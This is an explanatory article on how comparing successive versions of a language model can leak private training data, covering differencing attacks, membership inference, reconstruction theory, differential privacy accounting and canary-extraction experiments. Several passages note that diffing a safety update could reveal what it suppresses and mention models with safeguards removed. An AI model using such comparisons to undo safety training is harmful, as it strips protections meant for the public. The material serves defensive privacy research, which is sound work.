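# Privacy and safety risks of releasing successive versions of a model

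## Model versions and who can compare them

Developers of AI language models seldom release only one version of a model. They retrain it on newer text, adapt it to a particular job, remove data that someone has asked them to delete, or change how it responds to dangerous requests, then release the result as a new version. The earlier version usually remains available, and anyone who can use both can give them the same inputs and compare the outputs. Training produced the differences, so they contain information about it. This is a privacy problem if the new data was private, and it may be a safety problem if the developer made the change to block something harmful.

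Suppose a company downloads a public language model, trains it further on several years of its own email, and installs it on employees' computers to complete their sentences as they write messages. An employee in sales has never seen the legal department's email, but she has the company's model and can download the public one too. She types "the acquisition of" into both. The public model gives the name of a small firm a probability of one in a million, and the company's model gives it one in five hundred. Neither model would suggest the name, because dozens of other words are more likely, but the two-thousandfold increase stands out. The numbers are illustrative, but the scenario comes from *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2020), which tests it on real pairs of models.

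### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list, which in current models often runs to a hundred thousand entries or more. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token on the list as the possible next one. These scores are the logits. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one. If *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, its probability is

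P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Software then draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. So a person who can see the probabilities can calculate how likely any sentence is under each version, including sentences that neither version would produce unprompted.

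Providers that share these probabilities usually give their logarithms, called log probabilities. A complete list of log probabilities is nearly as informative as the logits themselves, because the conversion loses only a constant that can be added to every logit without changing the probabilities.

The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that the model combines with the input to arrive at the logits. Training sets them. At each step the training software takes a small batch of examples, measures how badly the model predicted them, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In the notation of Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, a step on a batch of *B* examples changes the weights θ to

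θ′ = θ − (η/B) Σⱼ ∇ℓⱼ(θ),

where ℓⱼ is the error on example *j*, ∇ℓⱼ is its slope with respect to the weights, and η sets the size of the step. Every example contributes its own term to the sum. If a developer continues training from an old version, the difference between the old weights and the new ones is therefore an accumulation of contributions from the examples used in between. They overlap and carry no labels, which is why getting anything out of them takes work.

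### How a new version arises

The most thorough way to make a new version is to retrain from random weights on the old and new data combined. This is expensive, and it makes later comparisons between versions slightly less precise, because two models that start from different random weights differ somewhat even if their data is identical.

Continued training takes less compute than retraining from scratch because the developer starts from the current weights and trains on the new data, alone or mixed with older data. Jagielski and colleagues describe this as routine in industry. They note that the machine-learning platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google all support automatic updates, which often run when a day's or a week's worth of new data arrives. A news recommender may get a new version daily.

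In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model, called the base model, further on a smaller, chosen dataset to produce a new version, called a fine-tune. The email software above is a fine-tune of a public base model. Although the dataset is small, ordinary fine-tuning typically changes all the weights, so its effects also appear on text unrelated to the new data. The size of the change depends greatly on the method. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, fine-tuned a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family for 16 steps of one example each. The weights moved more than a thousand times as far with ordinary fine-tuning as with LoRA, a popular method that saves computing resources by training only a small set of added numbers.

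A developer can also create a new version by removing training data. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and a developer who honours such a request may retrain the model without the data or use unlearning, which takes less computation and is meant to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on the data. In this case, the older version draws on more data than the newer one. The update set is the training data added or removed between two versions.

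The remaining route is safety training, in which a developer takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it to behave in certain ways, for instance to refuse help with weapons. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) points out that this later training is a form of fine-tuning, that many safety-relevant behaviours first emerge during it, and that developers often build new releases by refining earlier ones. A safety update is therefore mechanically much the same as the company's email project, and there is at least a case for expecting both to leave similar traces.

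### What an outsider can see

How much a comparison reveals depends first on what the outsider can observe. At the lowest level of access, she sees only text answers, as customers of Anthropic's Claude models do. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its guide to using OpenAI's software with Claude, the field for log probabilities is always empty. Anthropic has also withdrawn the settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens, so a careful comparison requires many sampled answers.

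Comparing only the text that two versions produce can still reveal quite a lot. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave a thousand prompts from real chatbot conversations to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and used other language models to look for systematic differences in the answers. They found changes that Google had not documented, including a rise from 0.7% to 13.9% in the share of answers containing a table. But when they examined a model fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman, they missed the assumption because it did not show in the answers to their prompts.

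At the next level of access, the provider returns the log probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* sets the maximum at 20. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced a similar feature for Gemini on Google's cloud service, to help developers understand why the model chose one word over another. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a paper on watermarking, gives the limits as 20 for Gemini and 5 for Alibaba's Qwen service. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and got log probabilities from only 164 of the 710 model endpoints that responded.

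Customers cannot get log probabilities from some of the strongest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove requests for log probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering, and they cannot turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. They can turn it off on the slightly older GPT-6 Sol. Anyone comparing GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol therefore has only text from the newer model, even if the older one provides more.

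Log probabilities for just twenty of a hundred thousand possible tokens can reveal very small changes to a model. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token in return, and compared the average log probabilities of two sets of replies. In controlled tests, this method detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. They also monitored 189 commercial endpoints for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. They could not confirm most of these or tell what kind of change each was, and some may have been changes to the serving software rather than to the model. A customer who saves these log probabilities also keeps a partial record of a version after the provider has replaced it.

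The next level is access to the full set of logits. Commercial providers do not normally offer this, so it is mostly limited to people who run the model themselves and auditors with a special arrangement. This level is also not completely separate from the one below, since researchers have used the log probabilities that providers return to work out proprietary details of a model's internal design.

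The highest level of access is to the weights themselves. Someone with both versions' weights can compute all the logits, inspect the intermediate calculations, and subtract one version's weights from the other's. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. A product that runs its model on the user's device, such as a predictive keyboard, also gives the user a copy of the weights, even if the maker has tried to hide them.

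Someone comparing two models may have more access to one than to the other. In the email case, the base model's weights are public, but the employee sees only as much of the fine-tuned model's output as the company's software shows. The more restricted model largely limits what the employee can learn from the comparison. The company controls access to that model, and Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues list restricting the output as a promising defence.

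### Which pairs exist, and why they last

Outsiders can compare the text outputs of many pairs of model versions. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed sixteen active Claude models, including five successive versions of Claude Opus from 4.6 to 5.5. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. An outsider cannot tell from consecutive version numbers whether the company trained one model from the other, so the two models compared may differ by a small update or may have been trained separately.

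OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, and advises customers to run the same representative requests on the old model and its replacement before they switch. It plans to keep its two dated versions of GPT-4o, from August and November 2024, available until January 14, 2027. OpenAI also keeps customers' fine-tuned models running until it shuts down their base model, so customers can compare a fine-tuned model with its base for as long as the fine-tuned model is in service.

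A provider that keeps its weights to itself can end all this. Requests to a retired Claude model simply fail. Anthropic preserves the weights, and hopes at some point to make past models publicly available again, but the decision is the company's. (Answers that customers have already saved are beyond its reach.)

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Every download is a complete copy that works without further contact with the developer, and deleting the original page does not affect it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, treats this permanence as a basic property of such models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that copies spread quickly, and that Hugging Face, a site where people share models, already hosts thousands of variants from which someone has deliberately removed the safeguards.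 Each of those variants can be compared with its original, and the difference between the two is roughly the safety training.

Old copies of a model tend to remain in circulation after an update, even without publication. Some users are slow to install the new version, and others may have copied the old one. Each new version can be compared with every earlier one still in circulation, so the number of possible comparisons grows faster than the number of releases. Ten versions make 45 pairs. A developer deciding whether to release the tenth has to consider the nine already out, including any released before it knew which data it would later have to delete.

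### What a comparison can give away

The leaks differ in kind, and some are much worse than others.

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record, which the attacker already has or can guess closely, was in a model's training data. The answer alone can be harmful. If a clinic fine-tunes a model on its patients' files, knowing that someone's file was among them reveals that the person was a patient. With two versions, the attacker can ask more narrowly whether the record was in the update set. With a series of versions, the attacker can also ask which update the record arrived in, which may reveal its date. In one test on small images of clothing, Jagielski and colleagues raised the accuracy of such guesses from 52%, barely better than chance, to 79% by using the updated model along with the original. Averages like these can understate the harm, because an attack that identifies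 one person with near certainty and fails on everybody else has a poor average score but is still serious for that person.

Reconstruction goes further and recovers the records themselves, and the attacker doesn't need a candidate record to start with. The employee who finds the name of the takeover target has partly reconstructed a record. If she can also extract the sentence around the name, she has reconstructed a piece of someone's email.

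The topic of the update set can leak even where no single record does. Kocher and colleagues studied a fine-tune trained on false claims about baking cakes and about comments in computer code. They recovered both subjects using only logits from a general collection of text. They also found a cluster of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. If a company updated a model on recent email full of plans for layoffs, a leak of the topic alone would be damaging.

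The last kind of leak reveals what the new version does, or refuses to do, that the old one did not. Researchers call comparing two related models in this way model diffing, and most of them use it to catch side effects of training or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the input switches on. An attacker could use the same methods to find out what a safety update was meant to suppress. Attackers have long done this with software, comparing a patched program with the unpatched one to find the vulnerability that the patch fixed.

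Most of the controlled experiments test how much of the update set an outsider can recover from a pair of versions, and under what conditions. It is much less settled whether their results carry over to changes made for safety. A private record is a specific piece of text, which an attacker either recovers or does not, whereas a change in behaviour is spread over many possible inputs, so an attacker might notice it easily but struggle to identify exactly what changed.

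A third question is whether developers can learn from statistical agencies, which have dealt with cumulative disclosure for far longer. The US Census Bureau publishes many tables about the same people, and a study of its 2010 census tested how well an attacker could reconstruct individual responses from them. For 2020 the bureau adopted differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the published figures, but adding noise to the figures was banned in 2026. Published tables are as hard to take back as published weights. However, the bureau knows in advance which questions its tables can be used to answer, and a developer doesn't know this about a language model, so it is unclear how many of the census lessons transfer.

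## Theory: why two releases reveal more than one

A company with 1,000 employees publishes their mean salary, which is 50,000. One person joins, and the company publishes the new mean, 50,150. Neither figure reveals what anybody earns. But the mean multiplied by the number of employees is the total payroll, so anyone who kept the first figure can subtract one payroll from the other and get the newcomer's salary:

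1,001 × 50,150 − 1,000 × 50,000 = 200,150.

Rounding the means makes the calculated salary less exact, because multiplying by a thousand magnifies the rounding error too. If the company rounds both means to the nearest whole unit, the result could be wrong by about 1,000, which hardly protects someone earning 200,150. Rounding to the nearest hundred raises the possible error to about 100,000, while the published means remain accurate to a tenth of a percent. A small inaccuracy in a figure about many people can therefore give one of them considerable protection, at least against a single subtraction.

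Counts leak information in the same way. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that pays for its staff's health care and regularly receives a count of how many are getting prenatal care. If the count goes up on the day a new employee starts, or on the day someone takes time off for a medical appointment, the employer can guess who is pregnant, even though the count includes no names.

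### From a mean to a model

Jagielski and colleagues give a general version of the subtraction. Suppose each record is a list of *d* numbers, such as a customer's spending in *d* categories. A publisher releases μ₀, the mean of the first *n* − *t* records, and later μ₁, the mean of all *n*. The mean of the last *t* records is then

(n μ₁ − (n − t) μ₀) / t.

When *t* is 1, this is the newcomer's own record. When *t* is larger, the attacker gets only an average over the newcomers and needs membership inference to find out whether a particular person is among them.

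To test whether a person's record is in the data, the attacker checks whether the mean leans towards it. Every record in the data pulls the mean slightly towards itself. In any one category, chance variation in the other records swamps this pull. But the pull is towards the record in every category, while the chance variation has no consistent direction, so the evidence builds up as *d*, the number of categories, grows. The signal-to-noise ratio is about √(d/n), where *n* is the number of records. A single mean therefore reveals membership only if each record contains many more numbers than there are records. Subtraction replaces *n* with *t*, the number of records in the update set, so the attacker has to pick out one record from that set instead of from the whole dataset.

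An attacker can be much more accurate with two releases than with one. Jagielski and colleagues prove limits on the attacker's accuracy for data that follows a bell curve. Consider a dataset of ten million records, each containing 10,000 numbers, where the last ten records arrived in an update. The limits imply that an attacker who has only the final mean guesses right less than 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. An attacker who has the means from before and after the update is right at least 99.99% of the time.

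A trained model is more complicated than a mean, but a training step has a similar effect. In the simplest case, the model is a single point θ, and its error on a record *x* is the squared distance between them. One step of training on *x* moves θ a fixed fraction of the way towards *x*, which multiplies the error on *x* by (1 − 2η)², where η is the step size. If η is 0.1, the error falls to 64% of what it was. The error on any other record would change by exactly this factor only by coincidence, so an attacker who knows η can tell for certain whether the step used *x*. With billions of weights and many records in each batch, the attacker can no longer be certain, but the change in error on a record is still an obvious thing to measure.

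The attacker does need to know how large the error is. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that the old version adds nothing for an attacker who sees only whether each version classifies a record correctly. The proof assumes that the old version is equally accurate on the update records and on other unseen records, and that the new version is more accurate on the update records. The attacker's best strategy is then to guess that a record was in the update set whenever the new version classifies it correctly. A provider that returns only answers therefore withholds much of the information that makes a pair of versions useful to an attacker.

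### Many accurate answers about the same people

Rounding to the nearest hundred kept a single subtraction from revealing the newcomer's exact salary. It would protect her much less if the company also published rounded means by department, age group and length of service, since each figure further limits what the salaries could be. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how much an attacker can learn by combining such figures.

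They considered a dataset of *n* people in which each person has one secret bit, for instance a 1 for having some disease and a 0 for not having it. The attacker asks how many people in a given group have a 1, and the publisher answers each time with an error of at most *E*. Dinur and Nissim proved two main results about what she can recover:

- If she gets an answer for every possible group, she can recover the bits of all but 4*E* people.
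- If she asks only about randomly chosen groups, in a number proportional to *n*, she can very probably recover the bits of all but some constant times *E*² people, and a computer can do the work quickly.

The second result matters only when *E* is well below √n, the threshold people usually quote. For a dataset of a million people, √n is 1,000, so an error of a few dozen per count would not prevent a nearly complete reconstruction from several million counts.

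Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, give a short proof of the first result. The attacker picks any assignment of bits that fits every answer to within *E*. At least one exists, because the true bits fit. Suppose her assignment is wrong about more than 4*E* people. Then she gave a 0 to more than 2*E* people whose true bit is 1, or a 1 to more than 2*E* people whose true bit is 0. In the first case, the true count for the group of exactly those people is more than 2*E*, so the publisher's answer was more than *E*. Her assignment makes that count zero, which is not within *E* of the answer, so she could not have picked it. The other case works the same way. She has asked about every group, so she doesn't have to know which one exposes the mistake.

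Asking about every group takes 2ⁿ questions, which is impractical for more than a few dozen people. The faster attack asks about random groups instead. If two assignments differ on *m* people, their counts for a random group will often differ by roughly √m or more. Answers accurate to within *E* therefore rule out nearly all assignments with many more than *E*² mistakes. Linear programming, a standard technique for solving large systems of inequalities, then finds one of the remaining assignments.

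Publishers seldom let anyone ask about arbitrary groups, but this restriction protects people less than it seems to. As Cohen and colleagues explain, an attacker can ask about ordinary attributes instead, such as how many people have blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August, and the fast attack still works if only three-quarters of the answers are accurate. Some of them used such methods against Diffix, a commercial system for safely answering questions about private data, and the Census Bureau tried reconstruction on its own 2010 tables. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) points out that the theorem also applies in principle to fixed tables with enough cells, whatever kind of noise the publisher adds, as long as the noise stays within the limit.

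Cohen and colleagues quote a textbook summary of the result: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy." How many is too many depends on the data and the questions. For some families of questions, including histograms, a publisher can protect people with errors well below √n. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) adds that the theorem does not imply that every database can be uniquely recovered, since many different databases may fit the same published figures.

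Errors above the threshold do not guarantee privacy either. A publisher could discard a random half of the records and answer from the rest, scaling up the counts. The errors would be around √n or somewhat more, and nobody could recover three-quarters of the bits, because half of them are gone. But the answers might reveal everything about the people whose records the publisher kept.

The theorem applies to model versions only by analogy. A language model will respond to any number of inputs, and each new version adds another set of responses that depend on largely the same data. But the responses are not counts, and nobody knows how accurately they measure the training data, so a developer can't use the theorem to calculate how many versions are too many. The theorem is still a good reason to doubt any assessment that treats each release separately.

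### Differential privacy

The reconstruction attacks led researchers to look for a guarantee that holds against every attack, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. They arrived at differential privacy. Let *M* be a procedure with some randomness in it that takes a dataset and publishes something, such as a table or a trained model. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record. Then *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

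Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, the publisher would have been almost as likely to release the same output without any one record. ε is the privacy loss, and δ is an allowance for rare failures. Steinke suggests keeping δ to one in a million or less, and the strictest form of the definition sets it to zero. The guarantee is a property of the procedure, so nobody can establish it by inspecting a finished table or model.

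Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, call the choice of ε a social question and have in mind values such as 0.01, 0.1 or ln 3 (about 1.1). Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that someone's record is in the data. If δ is zero, nothing she sees can raise her confidence that it is there above e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This limit is 52.5% for an ε of 0.1 and 75% for ln 3. For an ε of 5 it is over 99%, so it rules out little, although actual attacks may be far less successful than the limit allows.

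A publisher can meet the definition for a count by adding random noise with a typical size of 1/ε. In the prenatal care example, an ε of 0.1 means each day's count is typically off by about ten. An employer who subtracts one day's count from the next is trying to detect a change of one person in a difference that includes separate noise from each day.

### Adding up releases

If the publisher draws fresh noise for each release, the probability of seeing two particular outputs is the product of their separate probabilities. The ratios in the definition also multiply, and since e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁+ε₂), the privacy losses add up, a property called composition. Further calculation on the outputs adds no privacy loss, as Bun and Steinke (2016) prove in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* for the variant they study. The total therefore covers subtraction and any other comparison of the releases.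 A developer who has released ten versions has only ten losses to add, however many pairs an attacker compares.

Adding up the privacy losses from each release usually overstates the total loss. Steinke shows that in a standard example the total reaches that sum only if the noise falls on the same side in every release, which for twelve releases has a one in 4,096 chance of happening. Usually the noise falls on different sides, and the evidence about a person partly cancels out.

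Concentrated differential privacy takes account of this. It measures a release by a number ρ and requires the attacker's evidence, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, to behave roughly like a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, or better. The ρ values of successive releases add up, and the publisher converts the total into an ordinary guarantee with

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

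Suppose a developer releases a new version every month for a year, uses everyone's data each time, and spends a ρ of 0.05 on each version. Let δ be one in a million, so that ln(1/δ) is about 13.8. For one release,

ε ≈ 0.05 + 2√(0.05 × 13.8) ≈ 1.7.

For all twelve, ρ is 0.6, and

ε ≈ 0.6 + 2√(0.6 × 13.8) ≈ 6.4.

Adding up the twelve separate values of ε would have given about 20, and δ would have risen to twelve in a million. The better accounting gives a much lower ε, but 6.4 is still a weak guarantee. Setting δ aside, it allows the attacker who started at 50% confidence to reach 99.8%, compared with about 85% after a single release.

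The developer could instead keep the whole year to an ε of 1.7 by dividing the ρ of 0.05 among the twelve versions. Each version would then need √12, or about 3.5, times as much noise, which for a simple count would raise the noise's standard deviation from about 3 to about 11. The developer would also have to decide in advance how many versions to release, or stop when the budget ran out.

The privacy budget applies to each person separately. If a release doesn't use someone's data, its output is equally likely with or without that person, so it adds nothing to their privacy loss. If twelve models are trained on twelve separate groups of people, each person's data is used in only one release, and the ε for each person is 1.7.

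The privacy loss therefore depends on how the developer updates the model. A developer can start from last month's version, already trained with differential privacy, and continue training only on data from new people. The earlier people's data then affects the new version only through weights that are already public, so they incur no further privacy loss. If the developer instead retrains on everything each month, the people in the first version incur a privacy loss with each of the year's twelve releases. Continued training avoids this added loss only for people who appear in a single group. Someone whose messages are in both the March and the June data incurs a privacy loss from each.

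### Protecting a person and hiding an update

The definition compares datasets that differ in one record, but a person may have many records. Changing *k* records takes *k* steps, each of which can multiply the probabilities by up to e^ε, so the loss for a group of *k* records is up to *k*ε when δ is zero. In concentrated accounting, Bun and Steinke show that ρ grows by a factor of *k*², but the conversion formula takes the square root of ρ, so the resulting ε still grows roughly in proportion to *k*. If a company protects each email with an ε of 0.1 and one employee wrote 200 of them, the ε for that employee is 20, which offers hardly any protection.

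Dwork and colleagues call these two kinds of protection event-level and user-level privacy. They thought event-level privacy was enough for a website where people check whether they have swine flu symptoms, because most people would use it about once. It isn't enough for a search engine, where hiding any single search leaves the rest of a person's history exposed.

The largest group that a developer might want to protect is the whole update set. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that a strong enough guarantee for this group would defeat any comparison of the two versions, but would also prevent the update from improving the model much, because training without the update would be almost as likely to produce the same model. Suppose the privacy loss for the whole update is 0.1, and training on the old data alone has a 1% chance of producing a model that meets some standard of accuracy.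 Under the definition of differential privacy, adding the new data can raise that chance to at most about 1.1%, plus δ. They conclude that a useful update needs a large privacy budget, and that in practice differential privacy is more a defence that seems to work than a strong formal guarantee.

A guarantee for each record or each person avoids the dilemma, because a model can improve a great deal by learning what many records have in common. However, the model can then reveal this shared information. In the email example, protecting each message separately might hide the name of a takeover target that appears in one message, but it would not hide layoffs that hundreds of messages discuss.

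The dilemma is worse for safety updates, because they are meant to change the model's behavior. If a developer trains a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, a guarantee strong enough to hide the difference between the two versions would prevent the update from working. Differential privacy could still protect individual training examples, but an attacker may not be looking for those.

### What continual release can save

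The twelve monthly releases added up to a large total privacy loss because each one was computed afresh from everybody's data. Publishers can often do better by planning the whole series together. Dwork and colleagues, and independently Chan, Shi and Song (2010), studied this for a running total that the publisher updates *T* times, such as the number of flu cases so far.

A case from the first day counts in all *T* releases. If the publisher adds fresh noise to every total and simply adds up the privacy losses, the noise has to grow in proportion to *T*. The better method stores noisy counts for blocks of time of different lengths. Over eight months, each month, each pair of months, each half of the period and the whole period has its own block. The total after seven months is the sum of three blocks: months 1 to 4, months 5 and 6, and month 7. A case from the first month belongs to only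 four blocks, even though it counts in all eight totals. The publisher draws the noise for each block once and reuses it, so someone who subtracts the sixth total from the seventh gets only the noisy count for month 7.

For 1,024 releases, each case belongs to eleven blocks. In *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation*, Jain, Raskhodnikova and colleagues (2023) put the error of this method for *T* releases at about the square of log *T*, while no method can do better than log *T*. Going from a thousand releases to a million therefore raises the error about fourfold instead of a thousandfold.

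This matters for models because training also builds up a running sum of the examples' contributions to the weights. If a developer limits the size of each contribution and adds block noise to the sum, a single guarantee can cover the weights at every step, including every released version. Each contribution depends on the current weights, and therefore on the noise already added, but Jain and colleagues prove that block methods remain private when later inputs depend on earlier outputs. They note that their analysis covers a training method already in use. The benefit is greatest when each person's data enters the sum only once.

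For other tasks, repeated releases add much more error. Jain and colleagues also consider a publisher who must repeatedly name the best of many candidates, such as the most accurate of a large set of predictive models, as new data comes in. When there are enough candidates, the error has to be about the cube root of *T* times as large as for a single release, or roughly ten times for a thousand releases. Even a publisher who had all the data from the start could not avoid this. Training is also a search for the best model, so a developer can't count on the added error being small for every way of producing versions, only for those that reduce to sums or something similarly simple.

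Another option is to weaken the guarantee as data gets older. *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* (2024) describes counters that let the privacy loss on a record grow slowly over time, with an error proportional to log *T*. This might suit data that becomes less sensitive with age, such as search trends, but it would be a poor fit for medical records.

People who contribute data to every update are harder to protect. Dwork and colleagues prove that no method can keep publishing a statistic accurately while protecting a person's whole history if that person can change the statistic by a large amount many times. An employee whose messages go into every monthly version of the company's email model may face a similar problem.

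## Experiments: recovering training data from a pair of models

In 2020 Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues published the first systematic study of what comparing two versions of a language model reveals about text that only one was trained on. They trained the pairs themselves on public text, so they could check whatever they recovered against the exact update set. The models were tiny by current standards, but later work on larger ones builds on the same comparison.

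### Searching for what changed

The attacker in the study can enter any text into both versions and see the probability of every possible next token. She has no access to the weights and needs no knowledge of the training data. For a phrase of *n* tokens she computes the differential score, which is the new probability minus the old one, summed over the tokens:

DS(t₁…tₙ) = Σᵢ [p_new(tᵢ | t₁…tᵢ₋₁) − p_old(tᵢ | t₁…tᵢ₋₁)].

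A five-token phrase can score at most 5. In practice the limit is about 4, because neither version can predict the first token without any preceding text. A phrase scores close to 4 if the new version gives each later token a probability near 1 and the old version gives it a probability near 0.

This score gives little weight to words that become much more likely but remain improbable. In the email example, the name of the takeover target rose from one in a million to one in five hundred, which adds only 0.002. The researchers also defined a relative score, which divides each difference by the old probability, so the same name adds about 2,000. They used the relative score for real text because it was less sensitive to chance differences between models that start from different random weights.

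She cannot score every phrase, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ phrases of four words. Instead she uses beam search, which builds phrases one word at a time and keeps only the best at each stage. She scores all the single words, extends them with every possible second word, keeps the 5,000 best pairs, extends those, keeps the 2,500 best triples, and so on. But the search may drop a phrase that begins with low-scoring words before it reaches the distinctive ones.

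The researchers first tested the method with canaries, made-up phrases such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices". They trained one version of a model on ordinary text and the other on the same text plus several copies of a canary. The text came from the Penn Treebank (about 900,000 tokens), Reddit comments (20 million) and Wikipedia articles (103 million). Most of the models were recurrent neural networks, an older design. A small transformer, the design behind current language models, gave similar results.

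The canary ranked first among all the phrases the search found for most combinations of text, model and number of copies. Five copies in the 20 million tokens of Reddit comments were enough for a canary made of rare words, which scored 2.83. A canary that mixed rare and common words scored only 0.23 with five copies and 3.04 with fifty. The researchers contrast these results with an earlier experiment in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, using a single model, could not recover the middle word of a canary even when they supplied the other four. That canary was about twice as frequent as one that the two-model search recovered in full, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

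For a more realistic test, the researchers retrained the Reddit models from scratch on the same comments plus all the messages from an online newsgroup. They did this with a hockey newsgroup, which added about 1% to the text, and separately with one about Middle East politics, which added about 2%. Given no hint of the topic, the search on the hockey pair returned "National Hockey League champions" and "Minnesota North Stars playoff", but also "Intention you lecture me". Of ten phrases they examined from the Middle East newsgroup, only three appear word for word in the messages. "Arab governments invaded Turkey" scored well although nobody had written it. An attacker without the messages would learn the topic but couldn't tell which phrases were genuine.

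An attacker does better if she can guess how a sentence begins. "Turkey searched an American plane" appears six times in the newsgroup and never in the Reddit comments. Given the prompt "Turkey", a search using both versions of the model ranked the sentence second. With the same prompt, a search using only the new version did not rank it in the top 10,000 phrases, and it took the prompt "Turkey searched an" to bring it into the top 100. With no prompt, even the search using both versions missed the sentence, although its score would have ranked it eighth.

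The researchers repeated the paired search for three other sentences, supplying longer and longer openings of each one. The table lists each sentence's rank in the results.

| Sentence | Copies | No prompt | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey searched an American plane | 6 | not found | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Israel allows freedom of religion | 3 | not found | not found | 789 | 56 | 1 | – |
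| Iraq with an elected government | 2 | not found | not found | not found | 5 | 1 | – |
| Israel sealed off the occupied lands | 2 | not found | not found | not found | not found | 3,443 | 3 |

Common words such as "the" hinder the attack because their probability hardly changes between versions. For sentences that appear only two or three times, the attacker mostly uses the attack to confirm or complete something they already partly know.

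### What hides an update and what does not

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that mixing a few sensitive messages into a large, harmless update did not hide them. They added public Reddit comments to an update set containing fifty copies of a canary, then retrained the model from scratch. The canary scored 3.04 without the extra comments and 3.038 with as many extra comments as the original dataset contained. This makes sense, since unrelated comments should have little effect on what the model predicts after "NASA used deadly". The result was the same for the newsgroup phrases.

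Continued training exposed the canary somewhat more than retraining did, with scores between 3.25 and 3.56. For real phrases the gap could be much larger. After continued training on the newsgroup messages alone, "Little resistance was offered", which appears in them twelve times, had a relative score of 215, compared with 22 after retraining. Adding enough public data to the continued training did lower the phrase's score, to below 6. The most exposed setup tested was the one a company would use if it fine-tuned a public model only on its own email.

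They then tried three protections. One was to continue training in two stages, first on data that included the canary and then on public data alone, and to release only the final version. This cut the canary's score from 3.27 to 0.26. It adds little overhead, but it works only if nobody gets the version produced by the first stage. A developer who releases a new version every week would have to train each one further on public data before releasing it.

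The second protection limited the attacker to the most likely tokens from the new version but left her full access to the old one. The fewer tokens she saw, the less her extracted phrases resembled the newsgroup. This protected the update better after retraining than after continued training. Users lose nothing if the product shows only a few suggestions anyway, as a predictive keyboard does. Commercial providers' limits on log probabilities have a similar effect.

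Differential privacy stopped the attack but made the models much less accurate. The researchers trained on the Penn Treebank with fifty copies of a canary. At an ε of 5, the canary's score fell from 3.94 to 0.00045, and its first two words dropped from first place among all two-word phrases to about 9.5 millionth. But the model's accuracy at predicting the next token also fell, from about 23% to 11.89%. Even at an ε of 111, which guarantees practically no privacy, accuracy reached only 13.34%. These models predicted little besides the most common words, so the researchers were not surprised that the canary had disappeared. The guarantee also covered single sequences, so it did not formally apply to a canary with fifty copies. The experiment used a small model and the software of 2020, so it is a poor guide to how much accuracy private training loses now.

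### Testing for a known record

In membership inference, the attacker already has a candidate record, so they don't need to search for one. With a single model, the usual test is to measure the model's error on the record, because models tend to make smaller errors on their training data. This test is often misleading because some records are easy for any model. An older version helps because it shows how hard the record was before the update.

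Jagielski and colleagues measure the error, or a more elaborate membership score, on each version and combine the two results as a difference or a ratio. They add a constant to the numerator and denominator of the ratio to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. Which combination works better depends on how training reduces the error. The ratio is a perfect test when the error is squared distance, which a training step shrinks by a fixed factor, and the difference is a perfect test when the error is plain distance, which a step shrinks by a fixed amount. Real training follows neither rule exactly, but the ratio usually worked better in the experiments.

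The attacker also needs a threshold for how large a change must be to suggest that a record was in the update set. She can get one by training an imitation of the target model on similar data and updating it with records she chose. Or she can measure the change on records she knows were not in the update set, and flag only the candidate records that changed more than nearly all of these. The researchers also consider an attacker who has a pool containing the whole update set and an equal number of other records, and who splits it at the median change. They admit that this is a strong assumption.

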